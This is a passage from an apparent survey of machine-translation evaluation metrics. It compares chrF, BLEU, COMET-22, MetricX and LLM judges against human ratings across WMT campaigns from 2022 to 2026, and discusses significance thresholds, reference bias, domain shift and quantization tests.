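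Choosing the best of 26 candidates makes the problem worse, because one fluent Russian translation is enough to beat the other 25. An evaluator who scores a single system only has to handle that system's wrong-language outputs, and can follow Zouhar and colleagues' advice to identify the language first and give those outputs zero. The identification program's mistakes then affect the scores directly. In Kanojia and colleagues' project, the penalty also counted against correct Indonesian translations that the program mistook for Malay. An evaluator who used the same program to assign zeros would give those translations zero.

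## How well each metric agrees with human judges

COMET-22 can give credit for a synonym that chrF misses, but it also gives an empty line at least a third of full marks. Neither fact shows which metric ranks systems better. To find out, researchers compare the metrics' scores with human judgments, which is called meta-evaluation. The result depends partly on how they measure agreement, and WMT has changed its method for this several times.

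### Measures of agreement

WMT long used Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the metric's scores rise in a straight line with the human ones. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) notes that this measure is very sensitive to a single unusual system. Suppose people give five systems scores of 83, 82, 81, 80 and 30, and a metric gives them 80, 81, 82, 83 and 30. The metric ranks the four good systems in reverse order, but the correlation is 0.995 because both sets of scores place the fifth system far below the rest.

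Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the metric and the human judges put in the same order. Five systems form ten pairs. In this example, the metric agrees with the judges on the four pairs that include the bad system and disagrees on the other six, so its pairwise accuracy is 40%.

WMT used pairwise accuracy from 2021 to 2023. Its weakness is that every pair counts equally, even when two systems are so close that a different sample of texts could reverse their order. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which WMT has used since 2024, also compares how certain each ordering is. For systems A and B, a program randomly swaps the two systems' scores on some of the segments and recalculates the difference between their averages. It does this many times. The p-value is the share of rounds in which A leads by at least as much as it really did. A value near 0 means that A is clearly better,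 a value near 1 means that B is, and 0.5 means that the scores can't separate them. The program calculates one p-value from the human scores and one from the metric's scores, and then:

SPA = 1 − the average of |p(human) − p(metric)| over all pairs

The table gives invented p-values for three systems and two metrics.

| Pair | People | First metric | Second metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
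| A and C | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| B and C | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Pairwise accuracy | | 67% | 100% |
| SPA | | 0.953 | 0.583 |

The first metric ranks B and C in the wrong order, but this error matters very little because human judges could hardly tell the two apart. The second metric ranks all the systems in the right order, but its scores are almost the same where judges saw a large difference and far apart where judges saw almost none.

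A useless metric gets an SPA of about 0.5, not 0. WMT runs sentinel-src, the model behind its difficulty sampling, as a metric. It takes only the source text as input, so it gives every system's translation of a given source the same score. Its SPA in 2025 was 0.509.

At the segment level, WMT in 2024 and 2025 measured the share of correct decisions a metric made about pairs of translations of the same source. People often give two translations the same score, and the metric is then correct only if it also ties them. COMET-22 almost never produces exact ties, so the evaluation program finds the threshold that works best and treats smaller differences as ties. For example, it can count COMET-22 scores of 0.8312 and 0.8309 as a tie. The program can't break ties, so if an LLM judge gives both translations 90 and people preferred one of them, the judge's decision counts as wrong.

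People also find it hard to pick the better of two translations. When Tencent compared TransRubric with ten annotators for *Hy-MT3*, the annotators agreed with the gold standard on 54.7% of pairs on average, and TransRubric agreed on 59.9%. Experts made the gold standard by revising the annotators' own scores, which should have given the annotators an advantage.

### From WMT22 to WMT25

In 2022, the organisers of WMT's metrics task concluded that BLEU, spBLEU and chrF correlate poorly with human ratings and recommended learned metrics instead.

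The 2024 results supported this advice. That year's main comparison used MQM ratings for three language pairs and averaged the system-level and segment-level results. MetricX-24 and MetaMetrics-MT, which combines several metrics, tied for first place with an average of 0.725. MetricX-24's SPA was 0.873 for English–German, 0.789 for English–Spanish and 0.921 for Japanese–Chinese. Learned metrics again did better than BLEU, spBLEU and chrF, and the organisers found no sign that learned metrics were less reliable on language models' translations. A second comparison, with ESA ratings for nine language pairs, led to the same conclusion.

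The order of the metrics changed in 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 metrics on the outputs of around 20 systems per language pair. The table gives averages for the 14 pairs that had references.

| Metric | System level (SPA) | Segment level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASER-Ref (OpenAI's o3 as judge, with reference) | 0.846 | 0.549 | 0.698 |
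| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 | 0.674 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.672 |
| GEMBA-v2 (GPT-4.1 mini as judge) | 0.811 | 0.533 | 0.672 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.669 |
| spBLEU | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.668 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 | 0.657 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | 0.727 | 0.539 | 0.633 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.624 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 0.833 | 0.352 | 0.593 |
| sentinel-cand (sees only the output) | 0.572 | 0.494 | 0.533 |
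| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.505 |

Large LLM judges were best at ranking systems. On single segments, the best three metrics were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, which all compare the output with a reference and are not trained on human ratings. YiSi-1 and BERTScore compare vectors for individual words, while chrF compares letters. CometKiwi did worse than sentinel-cand, which scores the output without a source or a reference.

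LLM judges may do poorly on single segments partly because they often give tied scores. In 2024, a GEMBA judge ranked much lower against ESA ratings than against MQM ratings, and the organisers thought this was probably because the judge often produced ties while ESA annotators did not. Claude 4's very low segment-level result fits this explanation, but the published figures don't show how many of its errors were ties.

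Kanojia and colleagues tested three reference-free metrics on the same year's data to decide which one should select pseudo-references for WMT26. They scored 25,824 translations by 37 systems in seven language pairs and compared the resulting system rankings with the human ones using Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The table also gives the pairwise accuracy that each tau would correspond to if there were no ties.

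| Metric | Kendall's tau, systems | As pairwise accuracy | Correct choices between single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 0.29 | 64.5% | 58.3% |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.17 | 58.5% | 56.6% |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.12 | 56% | 55.9% |

Choosing at random would get 50%, so none of these results is good. The differences between the metrics were larger when Kanojia and colleagues looked only at the best-rated translation of each paragraph. There the correlation with human scores was 0.495 for MetricX, 0.166 for xCOMET and 0.071 for CometKiwi. CometKiwi and xCOMET can still be used to separate usable translations from broken ones, but they are of little help in choosing between good ones. A fixed combination of all three metrics had a tau of 0.26, slightly worse than MetricX alone.

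### The WMT26 results

The 2026 task used contrastive ESA scores as its gold standard. WMT also replaced the segment-level measure with Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which correlates the metric's score differences with the human ones for translations that annotators saw on the same screen. Unlike the 2025 measure, PDP accounts for how much better one translation is than another.

*Hy-MT3* reproduces the organisers' results for the eight language pairs that WMT asked every team to prioritise: Czech to German and Vietnamese, Chinese to Japanese, and English to Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Indonesian and Northern Sámi.

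| Metric | Uses a reference | Segment level (PDP) | System level (SPA) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransRubric with Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.744 | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | No | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | No | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| bytepop_pro10 (combination of models) | Yes | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.826 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
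| spBLEU | Yes | 0.566 | 0.885 | 0.725 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B as judge) | No | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.677 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

The best LLM judges now agree with human judges most closely on both single segments and whole systems, without using a reference translation. Their lead over chrF is much larger for single segments (about 0.14) than for whole systems (about 0.03). But gemba-poly did worse than chrF on both measures when run with Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model.

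chrF's lead over COMET-22 is only 0.010, and it comes entirely from ranking systems. On single segments COMET-22 was slightly better. The system-level difference of 0.028 is an average over eight language pairs, so a shortfall of 0.22 in just one of them would be enough to produce it. Results for each pair would show whether chrF is generally a little better or COMET-22 failed badly in one language. The reproduced averages come without significance tests, so "about equal" is a safer reading than "chrF won". Even that is a long way from the 2022 advice.

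Tencent's result for TransRubric, an agreement of 0.832 with human judges, came from using Gemini 3.6 Flash without references. Tencent's own report used DeepSeek and Qwen judges with references to score FLORES-200 and WMT26, so the 0.832 doesn't measure how well those judges agree with humans. With the same Gemini model, the organisers' simpler prompt did almost as well.

### Why the string metrics caught up

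The new measures of agreement probably didn't cause the change. Lavie and colleagues pointed out that SPA averages segment scores, which is technically the wrong way to calculate BLEU or chrF for a whole test set. They therefore repeated the 2025 comparison with ordinary pairwise accuracy, which doesn't require this averaging. chrF went from 0.789 to 0.783 and COMET-22 from 0.709 to 0.701, so the difference between them hardly changed.

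Contrastive ESA can't have started chrF's lead either, because chrF was already well ahead in 2025, when annotators used ordinary ESA for 12 of the 14 language pairs with references and MQM for the other two. Ordinary ESA is also an unlikely cause, because learned metrics did better in the 2024 comparison with ESA ratings. Contrastive ESA may have raised every metric's agreement with the human scores in 2026 by making those scores less noisy, but nobody has published a comparison of metrics under both methods on the same translations.

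The string metrics also did better than COMET-22 in 2025, when professional translators wrote the references from scratch. This is evidence against machine-made references as the explanation. For 2026, Kanojia and colleagues tested the effect on chrF directly, using 1,363 segments that had both a pseudo-reference and a human translation. They ranked 30 systems by chrF against each type of reference and compared the rankings with those from human judges. Kendall's tau was 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with the human translations, so the type of reference made little difference to chrF there. They didn't repeat the test with COMET-22, so a machine-made reference could still affect the two metrics differently.

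chrF's agreement with human judges does depend on the quality of the reference translation. Lavie and colleagues compared the language pairs from 2025 in which people had rated the reference above every system with three pairs in which it had ranked around the middle. chrF's system-level agreement was 0.152 lower in those three pairs, while COMET-22's was only 0.043 lower. The two groups also differ in their languages, so the exact figures are uncertain. But agreement fell by 0.143 to 0.163 for all five metrics that compare text or word vectors, far more than for any other metric.

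The strongest evidence about what caused the change since 2022 concerns systems that WMT teams had tuned to score well on COMET or a similar metric. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems that were unlikely to have been tuned this way, mostly general language models and public translation services, COMET-22's SPA rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.786. The gap between them shrank by four-fifths, but COMET-22 still did no better than chrF, so tuning can't be the whole explanation.

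The organisers suggest longer segments as another possible cause. COMET-22 was trained mostly on ratings of single sentences, while the segments in 2025 and 2026 were mostly paragraphs. If length were the main problem, splitting the paragraphs should help. SEGALE-QE, a 2025 entry that extends MetricX to long texts, split each text into sentences, matched them with the source sentences, scored each pair and averaged the results. Its SPA was 0.654, against 0.681 for the reference-free version of MetricX-25, which used the same underlying language model. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because mistakes in matching the sentences could have cancelled any benefit.

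The range of languages in the 2025 task might also explain why chrF did well. In several of them, some systems failed completely, for example by writing Serbian in the wrong script or standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. If chrF did well because it caught these failures, it should be good at finding translations that people rated below 10 out of 100. Lavie and colleagues tested this in six languages. They calculated F1 using the best possible cut-off score for each metric. F1 is high only if the metric finds most of the failures and raises few false alarms.

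| Target language | Second human annotator | GPT-4.1 as judge | COMET-22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 39% | 30% | 36% |
| Serbian | 86% | 74% | 42% | 17% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% | 18% | 17% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% | 44% | 41% |
| Russian | 13% | 15% | 12% | 9% |

chrF was slightly better than COMET-22 in two of the six languages and much worse in Serbian. The high figures for Arabic mean little, because sentinel-src, which never sees the translation, gets 76% there. So chrF's good results probably don't come from detecting disasters.

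The choice of texts for human rating could also have given chrF an advantage in 2025. To save money, the organisers had people rate only the half of the texts on which the systems' outputs differed most, as measured by chrF. Those may be the texts on which a string metric can best distinguish between systems. Nobody has tested whether this affected the results.

### How large a difference has to be

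Even a metric that agrees well with human judges is little help in comparing two systems that score almost the same. The gap between their scores should be larger than the choice of texts could produce by chance, and large enough that people can also see a difference in quality.

Researchers usually use bootstrap resampling to check whether one system's lead over another depends on which segments are in the test set. Suppose system B leads system A by 0.8 BLEU on 1,000 segments. A program draws 1,000 segments at random from the test set, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates both scores. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If B leads in 970 of the rounds, its lead probably doesn't depend on a few segments that happened to favour it. Resampling can't reveal a steady bias in the metric towards B's style of translation.

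The organisers of the 2024 and 2025 tasks worked out how large a gap usually has to be to meet each condition. They fitted a curve to all the pairs of systems and found the gap at which a significant difference became 80% likely.

| Metric | Metric's own difference significant, English–German 2024 | Human difference significant, English–German 2024 | Metric's own difference significant, 14 pairs 2025 | Human difference significant, 14 pairs 2025 |
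|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 5.4 | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| spBLEU | 0.96 | 4.3 | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| chrF | 0.83 | 3.0 | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0043 | 0.018 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| CometKiwi | 0.0037 | 0.024 | 0.0046 | 0.048 |

On a 100-point scale, 0.0043 on COMET-22 is 0.43 points, so resampling usually wouldn't reverse a lead of 1 BLEU or half a COMET-22 point. To be fairly confident that human raters would find a significant difference, a researcher needs a lead of about 3 to 6 BLEU or 2 COMET-22 points. For BLEU, both thresholds are well above the old rules of thumb, which treated a lead of 0.5 as significant and a lead of 2 as an improvement that people would notice.

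In 2024, Tom Kocmi and three colleagues used a less demanding standard. They calculated how large a gap in metric scores must be for people to prefer the higher-scoring system 80% of the time, whether or not the difference in human scores is significant. Their thresholds were 2.34 for BLEU, 0.0056 for COMET-22 and 0.0053 for CometKiwi. The COMET-22 threshold is less than a third of the one in the table, so anyone who cites "80% confidence" should specify what the 80% refers to.

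BLEU's thresholds also vary much more between language pairs than COMET-22's. In 2024, the BLEU difference that predicted a significant difference in human scores was 1.4 points for Japanese–Chinese and 11 for English–Spanish, while the COMET-22 thresholds were 0.021 and 0.017. The English–Spanish BLEU threshold is not very dependable, because its predictions ranged from always right to always wrong when the organisers left out one system at a time. A researcher working on a new language pair would still be better able to interpret a COMET-22 difference than a BLEU difference.

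These thresholds change how some published comparisons look. In Zhu and colleagues' results for Germanic languages, NLLB led ChatGPT by 2.2 points on spBLEU and trailed it by 0.5 on COMET-22. The 2025 thresholds for a significant human difference are 4.0 and 1.7 points, so neither lead was large enough to expect people to confirm it. (The comparison is rough, because an average over eight languages is steadier than a score for one.)

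Lavie and colleagues warn that their thresholds don't replace significance tests or human evaluation. The thresholds also describe typical pairs of systems, so they don't protect against misleading scores when a team has tuned one of the systems to the metric.

### Subjects the metrics haven't seen

Learned metrics are trained on WMT ratings and mostly tested on WMT data, so they may agree well with people on WMT's news texts but badly on a drug leaflet. Vilém Zouhar and colleagues tested this in 2024 with MQM ratings of biomedical translations in 11 language directions. Relative to metrics that aren't trained on ratings, trained metrics did worse on the biomedical texts than on WMT's usual material, apparently because they had adapted too closely to WMT's subjects. A WMT result such as MetricX-24's 0.725 therefore probably somewhat overstates how well the metric agrees with people on specialised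 texts. chrF has no training data, so it can't have this problem.

Results from 2026 show another difficulty with varied texts. Kanojia and colleagues used MetricX-24 to select their pseudo-references, and WMT's annotators later rated most of them. The table compares the average MetricX score with the average human rating for each kind of text.

| Kind of text | MetricX-24 (lower is better) | Human rating out of 100 |
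|---|---|---|
| Transcribed speech | 1.99 | 63.2 |
| Software | 2.59 | 86.8 |
| School material | 4.35 | 81.8 |
| Fact-checking | 5.29 | 85.2 |
| Social media | 8.13 | 68.5 |
| News | 8.81 | 82.6 |

Speech has the best MetricX score of the six kinds of text and news has the worst, but the annotators scored speech lowest, almost 20 points below news. Part of the reason is that the researchers scored speech one utterance at a time and news by the paragraph, and MetricX predicts a penalty that tends to grow with length. The annotators also had the original videos, so they could catch mistakes that a text-only metric cannot detect. Speech was harder for other systems as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 74.7 on documents with a video or screenshot and 88.6 on documents with only text.

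A developer who compared the MetricX averages for speech and news would conclude that a model translates speech better than news, but human judges found the reverse. Comparing two systems on the same speech transcripts removes the effect of text length, but the video is still missing.

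## Why the metrics favour different kinds of system

An agreement figure averages over every system in a competition, so a metric can do well overall and still be unfair to one kind of system. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TACTIC*, describe such a bias. They write that BLEU and chrF often favour services such as Google Translate and DeepL, while xCOMET, CometKiwi and MetricX give higher scores to leading language models such as OpenAI's o1, Claude and Gemini. They consider the learned metrics closer to human judgment and include BLEU and chrF mainly for completeness. (TACTIC is a translation method that uses several cooperating language-model agents, and has nothing to do with TACTICS, the paper on choosing test texts.)

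Their own results can't confirm this, because every system in their FLORES-200 and WMT24 tables is a language model. The remark relies partly on the earlier WMT24++ paper. In a proper test, both kinds of system must translate the same texts, and every system must have string scores, learned scores and human ratings. WMT's 2023 competition provides such data.

### GPT-4 against dedicated systems in 2023

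*Findings of the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT23)* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2023) describes the first General task to include large language models. The organisers added GPT-4 themselves, with five example translations in its prompt. Only one participant, Lan-BridgeMT, built its entry on large language models. Nearly all the others were dedicated translation systems, including six public services that WMT identifies only by letters. Human raters saw the source and the output but no reference, so they couldn't reward a system for matching the reference's wording.

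English to Czech shows the largest reversal among the directions with human ratings. The table gives scores for five of the 15 systems, with each system's rank in brackets.

| System | Human rating | COMET-22 | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONLINE-W (public service) | 84.1 (1) | 91.8 (1) | 76.3 (1) | 59.4 (1) |
| GPT-4 | 81.8 (2) | 89.4 (4) | 62.3 (13) | 37.8 (13) |
| ONLINE-B (public service) | 78.8 (6) | 89.9 (3) | 70.4 (2) | 50.1 (2) |
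| NLLB (weakened version) | 76.8 (10) | 87.1 (11) | 60.0 (14) | 35.9 (14) |
| LanguageX (participant's dedicated system) | 74.1 (15) | 85.4 (15) | 67.5 (3) | 43.1 (5) |

LanguageX beat GPT-4 by 5.2 points on chrF, well above the 2.8-point gap that usually meant a significant human preference for the higher-scoring system in WMT's 2025 data. Yet the raters scored LanguageX 7.7 points below GPT-4 and ranked it last. COMET-22 also ranked LanguageX last. Its error was smaller and concerned ONLINE-B, which it scored half a point above GPT-4 although the raters scored it 3 points below.

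The 15 systems form 105 pairs, one of which the raters scored as a tie. In the other 104, COMET-22 agrees with the raters 88 times and chrF 60 times. Half of chrF's 44 errors involve GPT-4 or LanguageX. But chrF didn't favour every dedicated system, as it ranked the NLLB entry in the table lower than the raters did. That entry is a deliberately weakened version that uses greedy search, always taking the most likely next word.

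GPT-4's rank among the machine systems in other translation directions shows how far the pattern extends. The organisers had not yet published human ratings for Hebrew and Russian.

| Direction | Systems | Human raters | COMET-22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 15 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| English–Hebrew | 12 | – | 3 | 12 |
| English–Japanese | 16 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| English–Russian | 12 | – | 4 | 7 |
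| English–German | 12 | 1 | 2 | 4 (tied) |
| German–English | 13 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Japanese–English | 17 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Russian–English | 12 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 13 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In this table, chrF and COMET-22 disagree mostly on translation out of English. In the three directions into English, their rankings of GPT-4 differ by at most two places. Ukrainian–English, which is not in the table, is an exception. COMET-22 ranked GPT-4 second of 11 systems there and chrF ranked it seventh, although it was only 1.2 chrF points behind the leader. COMET-22 ranked GPT-4 higher than chrF did, but it still put a dedicated system first in all five of the table's directions out of English.

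In the table's six directions with human ratings, the raters ranked GPT-4 at least as high as COMET-22 did. So COMET-22 was closer to the raters than chrF was in most of them, and if anything it underrated GPT-4. The exact order of the top systems means little, because GPT-4 was significantly better than every other system only in Japanese–English.

Experts also used MQM to mark errors in two translation directions, and their results support the raters' view of language models. In English–German, GPT-4 had the lowest penalty of any machine system, 3.72 against 3.95 for ONLINE-W. In Chinese–English, Lan-BridgeMT and GPT-4 had penalties of 2.10 and 2.31, and the next-best system had 3.23.

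Czech–Ukrainian and Russian–English are exceptions, since GPT-4 had the highest chrF score in both. In Czech–Ukrainian, chrF even underrated a dedicated system, ONLINE-B. The raters scored it almost the same as GPT-4 (83.7 against 83.6), but it came eighth on chrF, more than 6 points behind GPT-4.

### What the reference contributes

A metric that uses a single reference favours the system whose output is most like that reference. Hebrew–English shows how much this can matter, because WMT published scores against two references. The organisers suspected that the agency translating between Hebrew and English had edited the output of a public translation service, which they had told it not to do. The agency maintained that its translators had worked from scratch.

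| System | chrF, reference A | chrF, reference B | COMET-22, reference A | COMET-22, reference B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONLINE-B | 87.5 | 66.5 | 89.9 | 85.6 |
| GPT-4 | 71.4 | 69.5 | 86.9 | 86.4 |

Against reference A, ONLINE-B's chrF is more than 11 points above that of any other system, which suggests that reference A began as ONLINE-B's output. With reference B, GPT-4 goes from 16.1 chrF points behind ONLINE-B to 3 points ahead, although the translations are the same. COMET-22 also reverses their order, from a 3-point lead for ONLINE-B to a 0.8-point lead for GPT-4. A learned metric that uses a reference can therefore also favour the system whose output the reference was based on.

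The English–Hebrew references came from the same agency, and GPT-4 was last on both chrF and BLEU in that direction. Something similar may have happened in English–Czech, where ONLINE-W's BLEU is 9 points above the next system's. This is only a guess, since Kocmi and colleagues report no such suspicion for Czech and the raters also judged ONLINE-W the best machine system.

For Czech–Ukrainian, the organisers hired two translators directly because they had found edited machine output in the previous year's Ukrainian–Czech references. They told the translators to work from scratch and found no sign of machine translation in their work. GPT-4 had its clearest lead on chrF, 3.1 points, in this direction. That fits the idea that references edited from a translation service's output lowered GPT-4's scores in other directions, though one language pair can't establish the cause.

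If translators start from a language model's output, the bias should favour that model instead. WMT encouraged its 2026 translators to start from machine output, so chrF's bias towards dedicated systems may be weaker or even reversed on WMT26.

References can also be worse than the outputs. For Chinese–English in 2023, the experts gave the human reference an MQM penalty of 4.83, more than twice GPT-4's, and 11 of the 15 machine systems had lower penalties. A system that corrects a mistake in the reference loses chrF points for doing so.

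*REBEAL* (2026) argues that this is now a general problem and that metrics do not detect when an output is better than the reference. It tests chrF, BERTScore and several learned metrics in Chinese, German and Korean. Each of these learned metrics has a reference-free counterpart built on the same network, which helps separate the effect of the reference from that of the network.

### Less literal translations

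A language model may also lose points on string metrics because it translates more freely. Li and colleagues provide an indirect test, since their method encourages free translation. One agent writes a literal draft, a draft that follows the sense, and a free draft. A second agent combines them. Other agents judge the result for faithfulness, expressiveness and elegance, and the process repeats if the score is too low. The same model can serve as every agent, so its translations with and without the method can be compared directly.

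The table gives averages for FLORES-200 translations from English into German, Japanese, Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese. It also compares two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers. In each pair of rows, the second system spends more effort on the translation.

| System | chrF | BLEU | xCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-XXL | MetricX-24 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, five examples | 55.3 | 39.1 | 94.9 | 90.3 | 1.87 |
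| DeepSeek-V3 with TACTIC | 54.3 | 37.8 | 96.2 | 92.6 | 1.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no examples | 55.2 | 38.8 | 94.4 | 89.8 | 1.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 53.4 | 36.0 | 95.3 | 90.8 | 1.77 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, no examples | 48.4 | 31.3 | 87.0 | 81.3 | 3.49 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 46.5 | 26.0 | 90.9 | 86.3 | 2.69 |

In all three pairs, both string metrics fall and all three learned metrics improve. The same happens on WMT24 texts in the same languages. So the metrics also disagree when used to compare language models, and even when used to compare two ways of using one model. Freer wording is a plausible reason, but Li and colleagues did not measure how literal the translations were. They also had no human ratings, so the learned metrics might be scoring a more polished style too highly.

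The metrics rank models in the same order when the differences in quality are large. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, chrF rises from 42.6 to 51.0 and xCOMET from 77.5 to 91.5, and both metrics put the four models in the same order. The rankings differ mainly for systems of similar quality, which are usually the ones a developer wants to compare.

String metrics don't reward literal translation as such. *TACTIC* includes a sentence from a Chinese central bank report that begins with words meaning "actively use". Qwen2.5-32B follows the Chinese with "Actively use rediscounting and relending for agriculture and small businesses". The reference is freer and begins "Central bank lending for rural development and for MSBs" (micro and small businesses), so the model loses points for being literal.

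Free translation is a disadvantage when the reference is literal, as references written by translators often are. When FLORES is used to test translation into English, the reference is the original English text, so it doesn't have this tendency to be literal. That may be one reason DeepSeek-R1's advantage on the learned metrics nearly disappears in that direction, although its chrF is still 1.3 points below DeepSeek-V3's.

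### Do learned metrics overrate language models?

Zouhar and colleagues' tests with unrelated sentences suggest that COMET-22 sometimes gives credit for fluency even when the meaning is completely wrong. A metric with this weakness could overrate a language model that writes smoothly but changes the meaning. An extreme example appears in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), where Qwen2.5-7B has the highest COMET score, 0.432, but a BLEU of only 0.53.

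*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) treats the problem as a trade-off between adequacy and fluency that affects both the metrics and the methods for testing them. It also repeats the view that string metrics can't measure the quality of modern translation systems, though chrF's results at WMT in 2025 and 2026 make that view harder to defend.

WMT's 2024 results can be used to check the learned metrics against human judgement. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) lists human ratings beside AutoRank, an automatic ranking that combines MetricX and CometKiwi and in which 1 is best. The human ratings show that language models had become very good translators, so some of the learned metrics' preference for them was justified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in the top group of machine systems in 9 of the 11 language pairs. Its average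 human rating was better than that of every public translation service evaluated in 8 of the pairs, but worse than that of the best service in English to German, Japanese and Chinese. TranssionMT, a dedicated translation system, had the highest average in English–Hindi.

In some pairs, however, AutoRank preferred a language model and the raters preferred a dedicated system.

| Language pair | System | Human rating | AutoRank (lower is better) |
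|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | AMI (dedicated) | 73.3 | 3.7 |
| English–Icelandic | GPT-4 | 66.3 | 3.4 |
| English–Czech | CUNI-DocTransformer (dedicated) | 84.3 | 4.4 |
| English–Czech | Llama 3 70B | 77.4 | 4.1 |
| English–Czech | ONLINE-W (public service) | 89.0 | 2.8 |
| English–Czech | GPT-4 | 87.7 | 2.6 |

AMI comes from an Icelandic research institute, and the raters gave it 7 points more than GPT-4. Llama 3 70B's developers did not list Czech as a supported language, and its translations were almost 7 points worse than those of a dedicated Czech system. The AutoRank differences are small, but all three are in the wrong direction. Such errors don't always favour language models. In English–Russian, AutoRank put the service ONLINE-G slightly ahead of GPT-4, but the raters put it slightly behind.

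These results may also miss some errors, because the organisers used AutoRank to choose which systems people would rate. They generally excluded commercial language models and translation services ranked outside the top third, so raters might never have seen a service that translated well but scored poorly on learned metrics. Systems trained or selected with a learned metric cause a separate problem.

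Average ratings can also hide weaknesses in particular kinds of text. On one test suite from 2023, GPT-4 matched the best English–German systems on most subjects but did considerably worse on legal texts. On another, which tested grammatical gender, it was about 2% less accurate overall than the best system and was especially weak when the speaker was a woman talking about herself. A German translation with the wrong gender can still read well, so neither fluency nor a high average score rules out this mistake.

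More recent evidence suggests that chrF's bias against language models has become weaker, or at least less general. In 2025, chrF still agreed with human judgements slightly better than COMET-22 when Lavie and colleagues limited the comparison mainly to general language models and public translation services. If chrF had consistently ranked the services too high, it should have done worse than COMET-22 there. However, the result is an average over 14 language pairs, so the bias could still appear in individual pairs, as it did in English–Czech in 2023.

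### Two versions of one model

Metrics can disagree in the same way when a developer compresses a model. Quantization compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, which slightly changes its calculations. *Quantize, Qualify, Rerank* (Gowda, August 2026) compared versions of Google's Gemma 3 12B on 1,121 WMT25 segments, translating from Czech to German and from English to Chinese and Egyptian Arabic. The 16-bit version takes up 23.5 GB, and a 4-bit version 6.7 GB.

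He resampled the segments 4,000 times and counted how often the 16-bit version had the better average. A result near 100% means the metric consistently detects a loss from compression, and one near 50% means it can't distinguish the versions. The second 4-bit version in the table also uses 8-bit numbers for its intermediate calculations, and NF4 is a different 4-bit format.

| Metric | 4-bit | 4-bit with 8-bit calculations | NF4 |
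|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MetricX-24, with reference | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MetricX-24, without reference | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 98.2% | 56.0% | 99.4% |
| COMET-22 | 58.7% | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| xCOMET-XL | 35.3% | 53.2% | 10.1% |

chrF and MetricX detect a loss in all three versions, while COMET-22 and xCOMET don't reliably detect one in any. As a control, Gowda also ran the model in 32-bit precision, which should make practically no difference. COMET-22 preferred the 16-bit version to the 32-bit one in 93.3% of the resamples, so it was more certain about that difference than about any of the 4-bit ones.

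A larger test set would hardly help COMET-22. Gowda estimates that detecting the loss in the first 4-bit version, if there is one, would take about 85,000 segments with COMET-22, compared with 172 with MetricX and 258 with chrF.

Gowda relied mainly on MetricX because it had agreed well with human ratings at WMT 2024, where chrF ranked much lower. MetricX is a learned metric, but here it agrees with chrF, so the split isn't between string metrics and learned ones. Gowda had no human ratings of these translations, and he doesn't claim that people would notice the loss.

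Gowda, Gaido and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about 4-bit models in *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression*. They found that the best ones were about a quarter of the original model's size and that their scores differed from the original's by no more than the metrics' noise. They used only CometKiwi-XXL and MetricX, both without references, because WMT had not yet released the reference translations.

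Even those two metrics sometimes gave conflicting results on whether compression had helped. For Czech to German, an 8-bit version from the Italian research institute FBK raised the CometKiwi-XXL score from 56.26 to 56.97 but worsened the MetricX score from 6.31 to 6.91. A developer who reported only one of these metrics could therefore claim that the smaller model translates better or worse than the original, depending on which metric they chose.

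## When a system is tuned to the metric that scores it

Many developers use a metric while building a system, to pick its training data, reward it during training or choose between its finished translations. This makes the metric a less independent measure of the result. A developer who merely reports the more favourable of two metrics is at least choosing between independent measurements.

### How a metric gets into a system

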